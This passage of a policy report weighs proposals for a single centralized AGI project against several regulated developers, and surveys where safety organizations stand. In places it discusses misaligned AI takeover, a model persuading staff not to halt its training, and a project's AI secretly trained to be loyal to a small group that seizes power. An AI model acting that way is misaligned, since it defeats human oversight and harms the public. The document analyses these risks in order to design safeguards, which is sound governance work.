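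The most sweeping plan is the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member countries would enforce a moratorium on advanced AI development everywhere else. Companies could still build narrow AI for particular tasks. The plan amounts to a worldwide halt with one exception, much like one of the endings that MIRI's draft treaty allows for. Their paper sets aside the question of whether governments would agree to it.

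Miles Brundage made a milder case in December 2024, soon after leaving OpenAI, where he had advised on the company's readiness for AGI. He wanted a "CERN for AI", in which many countries and companies would pool resources to develop advanced AI safely and securely.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher whose ideas MIRI used for its national project scenario, is more concerned with beating China. In *IV. The Project*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the US government will have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. He thinks this could happen without nationalization, perhaps through a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government. The venture's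 relationship with the Pentagon could resemble Boeing's. He says his main claim is a prediction, but he also calls the project the only sane option, so he can fairly be counted as a supporter.

In its *2024 Report to Congress*, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. MeriTalk reports that this was the first of the commission's 32 recommendations. The government would fund leading AI, cloud and data center companies through long-term contracts, so the program could leave several developers in place. It would centralize AI development only if the government chose to fund a single developer.

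### Belfield's path from audits to one project

The most detailed plan is by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, who was also one of Sastry's co-authors. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes four institutions that governments could build over years or decades. The Future of Life Institute funded the work. Unusually, the plan begins with ordinary monitoring and ends with something close to a single project, with access to chips as the incentive throughout.

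The process starts with national regulation. A company would notify its government before a very large training run, and might later need approval. Data centers would send auditors anonymized usage reports, and auditors would check them by sending cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that is busy with an undeclared run can't answer in time. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but nothing about the work. If a data center with 100,000 chips hid a run on 10,000 of them, challenging 50 random chips would hit at least one of the 10,000 more than 99% of the time.

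An International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would then harmonize the national rules, check compliance and help members share the benefits of AI. Belfield expects it would probably consist of US allies, without China. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries the agency judged compliant. Stockpiling wouldn't help other countries for long, because chips become outdated within a few years. A country that was refused chips could qualify later by changing its rules.

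Up to this point, any number of companies in compliant countries could train frontier models. The fourth institution is a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and leading AI and chip companies, and it would develop in five stages:

1. The governments agree on a pilot project and order the next generation of chips in advance.
2. The partnership builds a cluster and trains a frontier model under tight security. Licensed companies in the member countries adapt the model and sell access to it.
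3. If the pilot works, the partnership buys the next generation of chips, and decides again every year or two whether to continue.
4. Chip makers sell their newest chips preferentially to the partnership, and perhaps eventually only to it. Private labs join, or build smaller models with the older chips it passes on.
5. The partnership becomes the main place where rivals such as China, which stay outside, can monitor frontier AI development.

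Belfield describes the fourth stage as a move "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". Private labs would still be allowed to train large models, but they would run short of chips. Training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year, so a lab whose chip supply lagged by a year could do training runs about a fifth as large as the partnership's. This figure is rough because some of that growth comes from buying more chips rather than better ones.

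The plan supports one fear of people who oppose monitoring, because a chip registry also makes it much easier to enforce an exclusive sale to one buyer. But the first three institutions can work without the fourth, so a government could build the registry and the agency and still have many AI companies. Belfield thinks the early steps make sense on their own merits.

To compare the partnership with its alternatives, Belfield ranks it against private companies and a single national project on seven properties:

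| What the project should be | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely accepted as fair | Partnership | National project | Companies |
| Protected against theft | National project | Partnership | Companies |
| Careful to test AI before using it | Partnership | National project | Companies |
| Free of harmful racing | Partnership | Companies | National project |
| Unlikely to provoke a conflict | Partnership | Companies | National project |
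| Hard for its owner to misuse | Partnership | Companies | National project |
| Achievable | Companies | National project | Partnership |

The partnership ranks first on five of the seven properties but is the hardest to achieve. If it can't happen, the ranking gives little reason to prefer a national project like Aschenbrenner's, because private companies rank above it on four. But the ranks don't show how far apart the options are, and someone who cares mostly about theft or safety could still choose the national project.

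The partnership's good scores depend on having several decision-makers. An ally could object to a reckless training run, and China would worry less about a surprise attack, since Washington would struggle to win over all its partners in secret. However, Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions and only consult the others, and he would put the clusters in the United States under American security. The allies' main leverage would be the threat to leave, which would be strong when the partnership needs Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chips for its next model, but would give them little influence over the models it already has.

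He chose the F-35 fighter program, which has an American leader, paying allies and private contractors, as his closest precedent. He admits that the program is also notorious for delays and cost overruns. He presents his paper as a contribution to a debate and doesn't claim to settle it.

### The case for one project

The arguments of Aschenbrenner, Belfield and others who favor one project come down to four premises:

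1. Western labs that compete with each other will cut corners on safety, and a single project would have no Western competitor.
2. A government can protect one project from spies better than several companies can protect themselves.
3. Pooling compute and researchers would widen the West's lead over China.
4. The project would spend some of that lead on being careful.

Rose Hadshar and colleagues at Forethought examined these questions in December 2024 and updated their analysis in March 2025. They mostly use "Western" to mean American, and they count both merging existing projects and closing all but one as centralizing.

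### Would one project end the racing?

Aschenbrenner describes the labs as start-ups under commercial pressure. If one of them found its safety tests ambiguous and wanted to delay its next training run by three months, it would have to trust the others to wait too, whereas a single project could just decide to wait. He doubts that regulation can solve this coordination problem, because he expects the decisive period to be more like fighting a war than writing safety standards, with the facts changing every week.

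Hadshar and her colleagues agree that one project would reduce racing among Western developers, but think the gain might be small. Teams within a project can race each other, and a government can restrain several companies by law. Competition also gives companies a reason to look for faults in their rivals' models, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

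Events in 2026 support both sides. Anthropic and OpenAI have each asked for common rules, so regulating several companies no longer looks far-fetched. But the United States still has no federal law that slows frontier development, and OpenAI complained about the cost of its September pause, as Aschenbrenner would have predicted. Forethought lists a failure to regulate as one of the main ways its conclusion could be wrong.

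### Is one project easier to protect?

Aschenbrenner argues that security alone is nearly enough to justify a government project, because safety precautions do little good if China can steal the finished model. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and protect a national project, says Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated all the frontier labs. Belfield cites a RAND scale with five levels of protection for model weights. In 2024 no company reached the third level, which should stop criminal gangs. Only the top two levels are meant to stop determined states.

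Reaching the top security levels might require staff to work in cramped rooms without windows or personal phones, and to go through vetting of their finances and private lives. Belfield doubts that any company would do this alone, because it would slow research and drive people away. He adds that some rules, such as refusing to hire foreigners, could be illegal discrimination unless the government required them. This is a good argument for government help, but the government could give the same help to four companies. Hadshar and her colleagues see no reason in principle why it couldn't, although they say they aren't security experts.

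A common reply to them is that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one, since a thief needs only one copy of the weights. If each project independently has a chance p of losing its weights in a given year, then the chance that at least one of n projects does is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If four projects each had a 10% chance of a security breach, the chance of at least one breach would be 34%. If government help cut each project's chance to 3%, the combined chance would be 11%, still nearly four times the risk of a single project with the same protection. The real gap is probably smaller because the risks aren't independent, since one flaw in widely used software could expose all four companies at once.

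Forethought responds that a single project would attract more serious attacks, and perhaps earlier ones. In the example, spies would have to become almost four times as successful against the single project to cancel out its advantage. That is a large increase, but the West's only AGI project would be an extremely valuable target. If the project grew much larger than the four companies combined, it would also have more people and buildings to protect. Hadshar and her colleagues conclude that centralizing would probably do more to keep the weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the most skill and would try hardest.

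### Would it gain a lead to spend on caution?

A country far ahead of its rivals can slow down without losing its lead. A faster American project could therefore reduce racing, because it would have more time to pause for safety work just before the most dangerous step.

If the three tenants, companies A, B and C, merged, their largest possible training run would double. When training compute grows fivefold a year, doubling takes about five months, so the merged project would be about five months ahead of where A would have been. This would be a one-time gain. Merging five equal companies would gain about a year. These gains would be useful if American labs really lead China by 6 to 12 months.

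Forethought describes several ways a centralized project could lose the time it gained. China might centralize too, and do it faster. A large government project would be more bureaucratic, and fewer independent teams might have fewer good ideas. Beijing might also try to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan, the kind of provocation Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn about. Politics could also keep the project from using its lead for caution. If Congress had paid for the project in order to beat China, its leaders would find it hard to announce a pause, even with a comfortable lead. It would be especially hard to stop a program dedicated to racing, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wanted Congress to establish.

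Some people favor one project for the opposite reason, that it would be slow. They point to nuclear fusion, where research seemed to stall after most of the funding went to one type of reactor, although others think better materials weren't available yet. If a single AI project were that slow, everyone would have more time to prepare. But it couldn't also widen the lead over China unless China slowed down too, so supporters have to choose between the two arguments. If the project were fast, people outside it would have less time to prepare for each new capability than they have now.

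### How much power would it hold?

Forethought gives several reasons to expect one project to have far more power than any single company has today. A single project would have no rival with the skill and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have little commercial reason to sell its best models, so the public would have worse AI than competing companies would provide. Forethought also argues that the fewer AI projects there are, the more closely each will be tied to the government, because there is only one President.

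In the worst case, a small group would use the project to seize power permanently. Someone could secretly train the project's AI to be loyal to them, and few independent experts would be able to notice.

Aschenbrenner thinks private companies pose the greater danger, because the chief executive of a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. He points out that the US military could already seize power, and that laws, courts and norms prevent this, including the norm that generals refuse illegal orders, rather than private companies with their own nuclear weapons. He adds that lab governance failed the first time anyone tested it.

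He is right that several private arsenals would be a strange safeguard. But the norm he relies on works only if people can refuse to cooperate. An army needs the cooperation of thousands of officers, whereas a project in which AI does most of the work might need only a few dozen people, so the old checks would protect the public less well from such a project than from the army.

### Forethought's verdict and how it could be wrong

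Hadshar and her colleagues say it is very unclear whether centralizing AI development would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. They also expect it to intensify the race with China, and they don't think several well-regulated projects would be much more dangerous than a single one. They call the piece a rough research note and say no one should be very confident that centralizing would be good.

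Whether a single project looks worthwhile depends heavily on how likely people think an AI takeover is. Hadshar and her colleagues put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and they haven't modeled the tradeoff. Suppose a single project would cut the risk of a takeover by a fifth but add five percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that both outcomes are equally bad. For someone who puts the takeover risk at 10%, the project would reduce it by only two points, so the project looks bad. For someone who puts it at 50%, the reduction would be ten points, and the project looks good. Critics add that a dictator needs an AI that obeys, so the more likely a takeover is, the less the danger of concentrated power should count.

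Other critics think the analysis treats racing too narrowly. On their view, each project that builds AGI is like a draw from an urn that contains a few disastrous balls. One bad draw could ruin everything, so the world should make as few draws as possible, even if nobody is racing. By the same formula as for theft, if each project had a 5% chance of building a disastrous AI, four projects together would have a 19% chance.

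The urn argument, which treats each project as a separate draw, is less convincing than the argument about theft. Labs share methods and staff, so an approach to alignment that fails at one lab may fail at all of them, and four projects would then be barely riskier than one. A single project could also make many draws, because each dangerous model it trained would count as one. A regulator who had to approve each large training run could limit the number of draws without closing any company. Four labs with different methods may also be more likely to find one that works, an advantage that Sastry and colleagues saw in separate teams.

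Critics also question who would run the project. A government could hand it to a loyalist who didn't understand the dangers, and there would be no careful competitor to fall back on. Forethought argues that a good single project and good regulation of several companies both depend on a competent US government.

### Safeguards inside the project

If the government might build such a project anyway, people can still try to make it safer. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes seven features based on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. She takes no position on whether centralizing is a good idea. Under her proposals, a large training run would go roughly like this:

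1. The technical team gives the project's board a safety case, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptable. Training starts only if a supermajority of the board approves.
2. During training, any member of the technical staff can have the run stopped by contacting one designated officer. The officer on duty has no contact with the model, so that it can't talk them out of it.
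3. Within about an hour, the person who stopped the run sends a written justification to the project's auditors and its risk monitoring team. Longer pauses need approval from more senior people, and the board has the last word.
4. The board votes again before the next phase of training, before staff start to use the model, and before the model gets access to new systems or data.

The President could also order a halt at any time. Other features include a protected way for staff to dissent, a division that tracks rival countries, limits on research done by AI, and a separate effort to develop verification methods, so that the government could switch from racing to negotiating.

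Hastings-Woodhouse's board would consist of civilian technical experts. One model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees US nuclear weapons sites. It has up to five members, no more than three from the same party, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms. That board can only make recommendations, but she wants Congress to give hers the legal authority to refuse.

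She points out that a single project could adopt one set of limits without worrying about domestic rivals, whereas Anthropic's safety policy lets the company lower its safeguards if a less careful rival is overtaking it. China would still put pressure on the project, and she accepts that fear of being overtaken could tempt it to tolerate some risk of catastrophe.

Hastings-Woodhouse's rules could stop the project for a long time. She thinks nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and that the project should train nothing without one, so she concludes that pauses are likely. A government that followed this advice would be closer to MIRI's position than to Aschenbrenner's. A government that had created the project to win a race would be tempted to weaken the board before accepting a pause.

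The features protect people from the AI much more than from whoever controls it. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves concentration of power outside her scope, apart from limiting the board to technical questions. The President would choose the board's members and could also direct how the government uses the finished model.

Forethought considers safeguards against that problem. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them. It could publish its capabilities and risk analyses. The law could limit its ties to the rest of the government and restrict its right to make money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby. In the most limited version, the project would run only the safety tests and the first phase of training, and it would have to share models nearly as capable as its best with several private companies.

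Hadshar and her colleagues doubt that such safeguards would last, because the safeguards would be a matter of policy. A company that stops selling good models loses customers to its rivals, but a project with no rivals would lose very little, and once it is powerful enough it could ignore the rules. They say they have seen no plan that comes close to solving this problem.

Belfield discusses an on-chip lock that several parties would have to open together before a large training run. Such a lock might help a little, because if Britain, Japan and the Netherlands each held a key, the US government couldn't remove their veto just by changing its policy. But it would have the chips in its own buildings and might defeat the lock. The veto would also cover only new training runs, so it wouldn't prevent misuse of a finished model. Belfield expects the US government to want the final say.

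### Is centralization coming anyway?

Aschenbrenner thinks a single project is inevitable. If so, whether to have one matters less than how to build it well. Forethought answers the three arguments it has heard for inevitability.

The rising cost of training pushes toward fewer projects but not necessarily toward one. If AGI would earn more than twice what it costs to train, a second company could split the market and still make a profit. Antitrust law also discourages monopolies. National security gives the government a reason to get involved, but it can do that through defense contracts with several companies.

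The remaining argument is that the leading company might improve its AI so quickly that it could dominate everyone else. Hadshar and her colleagues take this seriously and suggest making the leader accept outside oversight, sell cheap access to models close to its best, and sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. If training compute grows fivefold and algorithms improve threefold each year, selling those weights would keep competitors within about ten months of the leader. But if AI starts to speed up its own development, ten months could become an enormous gap.

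Events have so far followed only part of Aschenbrenner's forecast. He expected a frightening demonstration, such as AI that hacks critical systems on its own, to bring in the national security agencies. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came close to such a demonstration, but the voluntary White House accord in September left six companies in charge of their own work. His forecast runs until 2028, so it could still come true.

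Forethought has since worked further on what a good project would look like, including a 2026 design for an international project with a partial halt. This doesn't reverse the earlier verdict, because Hadshar and her colleagues had already written that the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects, and had asked for designs that avoid the worst outcomes of both.

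## How much of the safety community supports centralization

Nobody knows what share of the AI safety community would prefer one frontier project to several, because no known survey of people who work on AI safety has included that question. The available indirect evidence consists of surveys on related questions, open letters, and documents that organizations and their staff have published. Judging by those documents, very few organizations call for a single project, although some prominent individuals do.

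### Surveys on neighboring questions

The most careful survey comes from GovAI. In April and May 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, asked 92 experts how much they agreed with 50 statements about what AGI labs should do. Fifty-one replied, and about half of them worked at labs. Four of the statements come near the options in this debate:

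| AGI labs should... | Nearest option | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | Conditional permission | 47 of 51 | 2 |
| increase the compute for their largest training runs only gradually | Pacing | 41 of 51 | 2 |
| register large training runs with a state actor | Monitoring | 40 of 51 | 5 |
| not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones | Pacing | 21 of 37 | 6 |

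Support for registration is fairly solid. Even if all 41 people who didn't reply opposed it, 40 of the 92 people invited, or 43%, would still support it. But Schuett and his colleagues chose whom to invite and probably favored people they knew. They also suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, since an expert could support registration without saying which state actor should keep the register. Lab staff were less supportive of both registration and pausing than other respondents, though the differences weren't statistically significant.

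None of the survey's 50 statements concerned how many labs there should be. When asked what was missing from the list, two respondents suggested "merge-and-assist" clauses, like OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a careful project that was close to AGI. Such clauses would centralize development under certain conditions. The other 49 respondents were not asked about them, so the survey doesn't show what share of experts support them.

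*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), published by the research nonprofit FAR AI, is based on interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024 about how AI might cause a catastrophe and how to prevent one. Seven stressed regulation, usually safety tests before a model's release, while two others were unenthusiastic about regulation. Three wanted to slow AI development, and one explicitly opposed that. McLean warns that these counts are minimums, because he didn't cover every topic with every person. He approached several people at MIRI, but none was available, so the sample lacks the organization most committed to halting AI development.

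McLean asked two people whether advanced AI would leave one AI agent in control of the world or many, and both thought one was more likely. Their answers were forecasts about AI systems, so they are weak evidence of how many companies anyone wants developing AI. Nora Belrose, another researcher he interviewed, addressed that question more directly. She favored open-source AI, which would put the technology in as many hands as possible, because she thought AI was more likely to permanently lock in extreme inequality (about a 5% chance) than to take over (about 1%).

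Organizers of the Meta Coordination Forum, a 2023 meeting for people who run effective altruism organizations, also surveyed safety experts. Of the 54 they contacted, 19 replied, according to a summary by Justen, Base and Li on the Effective Altruism Forum. Most of the questions were about which skills the field lacked and how closely it should associate itself with effective altruism. In open answers about what AI governance needed, respondents mentioned more compute governance and a ban or pause on AGI. Respondents didn't rate each other's suggestions, so the survey doesn't show how many of them supported each one. Justen and colleagues say the results are best read as the views of safety experts whom experienced staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism know well.

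An older survey was better suited to measuring support for centralization, because respondents who wanted a single AI project could say so in their own words. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked 229 people in October and November 2022 for their "theory of victory", meaning their main plan for how humanity could manage advanced AI and reach a lasting good outcome. It received 107 responses, about twice as many as GovAI's survey. But Rethink Priorities keeps the results in a separate folder and asks readers to follow a policy on sharing them, which has kept them largely out of public discussion. The answers also predate ChatGPT and almost every proposal in this debate.

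Brandt and Segal surveyed foreign policy experts for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, and collected 362 responses between April and June 2026. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power by 2035*, they report how many actors respondents expected to be able to build frontier AI in 2035, not how many they would prefer. About 46% expected only two or three, and 54% expected dozens. Few chose anything in between. Among the 232 who gave their profession, 17% worked mainly in AI or computer science research.

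A person can expect concentration and fear it, so this survey doesn't measure support either. It does show that experts outside the field associate some safety measures with fewer developers. Forty-three percent of respondents said a binding international treaty would concentrate AI capabilities, and Brandt and Segal suggest that they may have been thinking of Cold War arms control. More than 60% said the same of nationalizing a frontier lab or of a serious accident.

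A useful survey would need to ask separately what developers should be allowed to do and how many developers there should be. Aschenbrenner and MAGIC would both allow only one developer, but for opposite reasons, so counting them together would give a misleading total.

Asking experts about specific policies would not settle how many of them support centralization either. *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a report by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes nine broad plans for getting through the arrival of powerful AI, which differ in how centralized development would be. Better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable under almost all of them, so an expert who supports it could favor either a single AI project or several. Delaney and colleagues rate how feasible each plan is and how well it handles the main risks, but they don't count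 the supporters of each plan.

### What signing an open letter shows

Open letters have many more names than the surveys. They are also easier to misread, because everyone signs the same few words.

The broadest statement was organized by the Center for AI Safety in 2023 and said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it. It recommended no policy, so a signature doesn't show whether the signer supported a halt or was racing to build the technology.

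The October 2025 statement on superintelligence was more specific. Its signers call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people have signed. A signature is good evidence that someone wants the most advanced development to stop for now, but it shows nothing about how many developers they want. Three people with very different plans could sign in good conscience:

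- one who thinks nobody should ever build superintelligence
- one who wants many companies to build it eventually, under strict licensing
- one who wants a single international project to build it once scientists agree on how

A missing signature is even harder to interpret. In comments on *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025), a post on the LessWrong forum, an OpenAI employee says he wouldn't sign because the statement is vague and nobody agrees on what superintelligence is. He also expects a prohibition to push companies or countries into developing AI secretly, which he thinks would be terrible for safety. Another commenter would have signed a version with only the safety condition, but he thinks popular votes are a bad way to make such decisions. Max Tegmark, who wrote the post, reports that someone at a leading AI company agreed with the statement but feared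 for his career if he signed. The OpenAI employee replies that nobody at his company should worry, since colleagues who supported an earlier California safety bill suffered no harm that he knows of.

The statement also leaves open who would enforce the prohibition. One commenter points out that in 1975 biologists agreed to a moratorium on some genetic engineering through consensus and moral pressure, without any law. If the prohibition could work the same way, someone could sign the statement without wanting a new authority. Counting every signature as support for central control therefore attributes to the signers a position they did not sign.

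In July 2026, more than 1,100 lab employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter launched two months before Amodei's essay with nearly the same title. Pacing applies to several developers at once, so signers can still want the companies to remain separate. Some could also see pacing as a step toward a halt, as Dean and Larsen do.

The large number of signatures shows that support for pacing extends well beyond the labs' chief executives. It isn't a count of the safety community, because signing a letter doesn't make an engineer who works on making models more capable part of that community.

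### The Future of Life Institute and ControlAI

Two advocacy groups are central to this question because they campaign in public for strong restrictions on AI.

The Future of Life Institute, whose president is the MIT physicist Tegmark, is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking all labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It also organized the October 2025 statement. Both call for a halt, the first temporary and the second conditional, and neither specifies how many developers there should be.

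Tegmark's comments suggest that he expects there to be several AI developers. He compares the rules he wants to those of the US Food and Drug Administration, which keeps a medicine off the market until independent experts approve it. Drug companies still compete under that system, and he expects market forces to produce powerful but controllable AI tools in the same way. Superintelligence would have to wait until someone could show that it met the standards, which may never happen.

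The institute funded Belfield's paper, but in 2024 it also offered grants for research on how to stop AI from concentrating power. Funding a study is weak evidence that the funder agrees with it, and here the grants would suggest opposite views on centralization.

ControlAI is a London-based campaign group that lobbies lawmakers to ban superintelligence and set binding rules for the most powerful systems. By the end of 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its campaign. The campaign does not address merging companies.

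The group's founder, Andrea Miotti, has gone further by co-writing the proposal for MAGIC, which would be the world's only developer of advanced AI. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and colleagues, would prohibit superintelligence for 20 years and set up an international lab where member countries pool their research. How close this comes to a single project depends on which models companies could still train outside the lab.

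A critic who says that ControlAI wants one global AI project can cite its founder's writing, but not what the group asks politicians to do. Such a project is compatible with the worldwide ban the group asks for. If a ban lasted for decades, someone would eventually have to decide who could lift it and build the first system, and a joint project is an obvious answer.

### Where each organization stands

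The table below covers the organizations mentioned most often in this debate, along with Belfield. The last column shows whether each position belongs to the organization or only to people who work there.

| Organization or author | What may developers do? | How many may there be? | Whose position is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Train and release models that pass government tests, with a waiting period before new models help with AI research | Several in democracies, with weaker competitors in China | Mostly its chief executive's; the company has adopted parts |
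| OpenAI | Pass capability thresholds by showing adequate safeguards, under a limit relative to people | Many | The company's |
| Google DeepMind | Roughly what Amodei's September plan allows | Unclear; Hassabis suggested a joint project in 2025 | Its chief executive's remarks |
| xAI | Roughly what Amodei's September plan allows | Not stated | A post by Musk |
| MIRI | No training above 10^24 FLOP | Any number below the limit; perhaps one project when the halt ends | The organization's call for a ban; staff wrote the details |
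| Center for AI Safety | Anything short of a bid for AI dominance | Several rival powers; no number of companies | Its director's, with two outside co-authors |
| RAND | No common position | No common position | Individual researchers' |
| CNAS | Use chips freely, if the government lets them buy the chips | Several in the United States, fewer in China | Individual researchers' |
| GovAI | No common position; some staff have studied monitoring and licensing | No common position | Individual researchers' |
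| Forethought | Depends on the design | Probably several, very tentatively | Individual researchers' |
| Future of Life Institute | No superintelligence until it is shown to be safe and the public wants it | Not stated | The organization's |
| ControlAI | No superintelligence | Not stated; its founder has proposed a single project | The organization's ban; its founder's plans |
| Belfield | Train with notification, audits and perhaps approval | Any number at first, perhaps one in the end | His own |

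GovAI shows why the last column matters. *New Survey* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), its summary of the expert survey, includes a notice that research posts represent their authors' views, not the organization's. Some GovAI staff discussed a joint project in the paper with Sastry, but that doesn't make it GovAI's policy.

Of these thirteen, only Belfield proposes deliberately reducing the number of Western frontier developers, and only as the last step of a plan. However, the table underrepresents individuals. Aschenbrenner and Brundage have both argued for something closer to one project, as has MAGIC, and the people who hold this view may have more influence than their number suggests. The table also covers only public positions, and someone who privately favors a national project may prefer not to say so, especially if they work at a company that it would absorb.

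### How the count depends on the definition

Critics get a much larger number if they use a broader definition of centralization. Each row below shows how many of the thirteen would qualify, and every count includes Belfield.

| What counts as centralization | Number of 13 | Added to Belfield |
|---|---|---|
| A plan for fewer frontier developers at home | 1 | None |
| The same, or a joint project that a leader or staff member has suggested or listed as a later possibility | 4 | Google DeepMind, MIRI, ControlAI |
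| The same as the first row, or moving chips into monitored facilities | 2 | MIRI |
| The same as the first row, or refusing chips to some buyers | 5 | Anthropic, CNAS, Center for AI Safety, MIRI |
| The same as the first row, or requiring approval or proof of safety | 5 | Anthropic, OpenAI, MIRI, Future of Life Institute |
| Any of these | 9 | All of the above |

These counts rest on some judgment calls. The second row excludes Forethought, which has designed an international project, because its researchers still think several projects would probably be better than one. The Future of Life Institute is in the fifth row because of Tegmark's comparison with drug approval. OpenAI is in that row too because it wants developers to prove their safeguards work, though it hasn't said who would judge the proof. If past positions counted, OpenAI would also be in the second row, because its leaders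 suggested in 2023 that existing efforts could merge into one project.

The share that supports centralization therefore ranges from one in thirteen to nine in thirteen, depending on the definition. Neither definition is dishonest, but the broad one puts OpenAI, which wants many companies to succeed, in the same category as a plan that might leave only one. It would also include the regulation of medicines and airliners, which is not usually called a monopoly.

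Refusing chips to some buyers is the strongest case for a broader definition of centralization, since it can leave fewer capable developers abroad. A Chinese engineer could reasonably say that Anthropic and CNAS favor centralizing frontier AI in the United States and its allies. The case for including chip consolidation is much weaker, and the case for including licensing falls in between. Licensing would directly limit the number of developers only if the regulator issued a fixed number of licenses, which nobody in the table proposes.

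### Tegmark's two camps

In his post, Tegmark divides the safety community differently, into a Camp A, which wants to "race to superintelligence safely", and a Camp B, which doesn't want to race. People in Camp A typically argue that superintelligence is inevitable, for instance because of capitalism or China, so their own company or country should build it first. People in Camp B think the race itself is the problem because it could end in extinction or tyranny. He adds that Camp A tends to prefer voluntary commitments and Camp B binding standards.

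He sees the 2025 statement as a way to tell the camps apart. He says he personally invited the chief executives of all the US frontier companies to sign it, and none did.

The table rightly puts MIRI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute in Camp B, and commenters on the post also put ControlAI there. But they point out that Camp B is divided between people who would never build superintelligence and people who would wait until it was safe. Several commenters think the two groups can settle this disagreement later because both want a moratorium now.

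The labs are harder to place in either camp. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, which is close to a typical Camp A position. But a year after Tegmark's post, he asked Congress for a binding law that would let the government block dangerous models, a policy expected of Camp B. OpenAI's leaders now say they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control to it, but they continue to build more capable models. Tegmark could say that these companies are still racing despite what they ask of Congress, and their actions support him. But the link he saw between racing and favoring voluntary rules is now much weaker.

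Hendrycks's views are also split. He opposes a bid for AI supremacy more firmly than almost anyone, but favors light-touch domestic law. RAND, CNAS and GovAI have no institutional position on whether to build superintelligence, so they fit neither camp. One commenter suggests a third group for people who are unsure whether alignment or stopping the race is more feasible and want to fund both. Another replies that hardly anyone who claims to be in that group acts that way.

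The two camps differ roughly over what developers should be allowed to do, and knowing someone's camp reveals very little about how many developers they want. Both camps include supporters of a single project. Aschenbrenner wants one so that the United States can win the race, while the MAGIC paper proposes one so that there is no race. Both camps also include supporters of several developers. Amodei wants a handful of regulated companies to keep going, and Tegmark wants many companies making AI tools that stop short of superintelligence.
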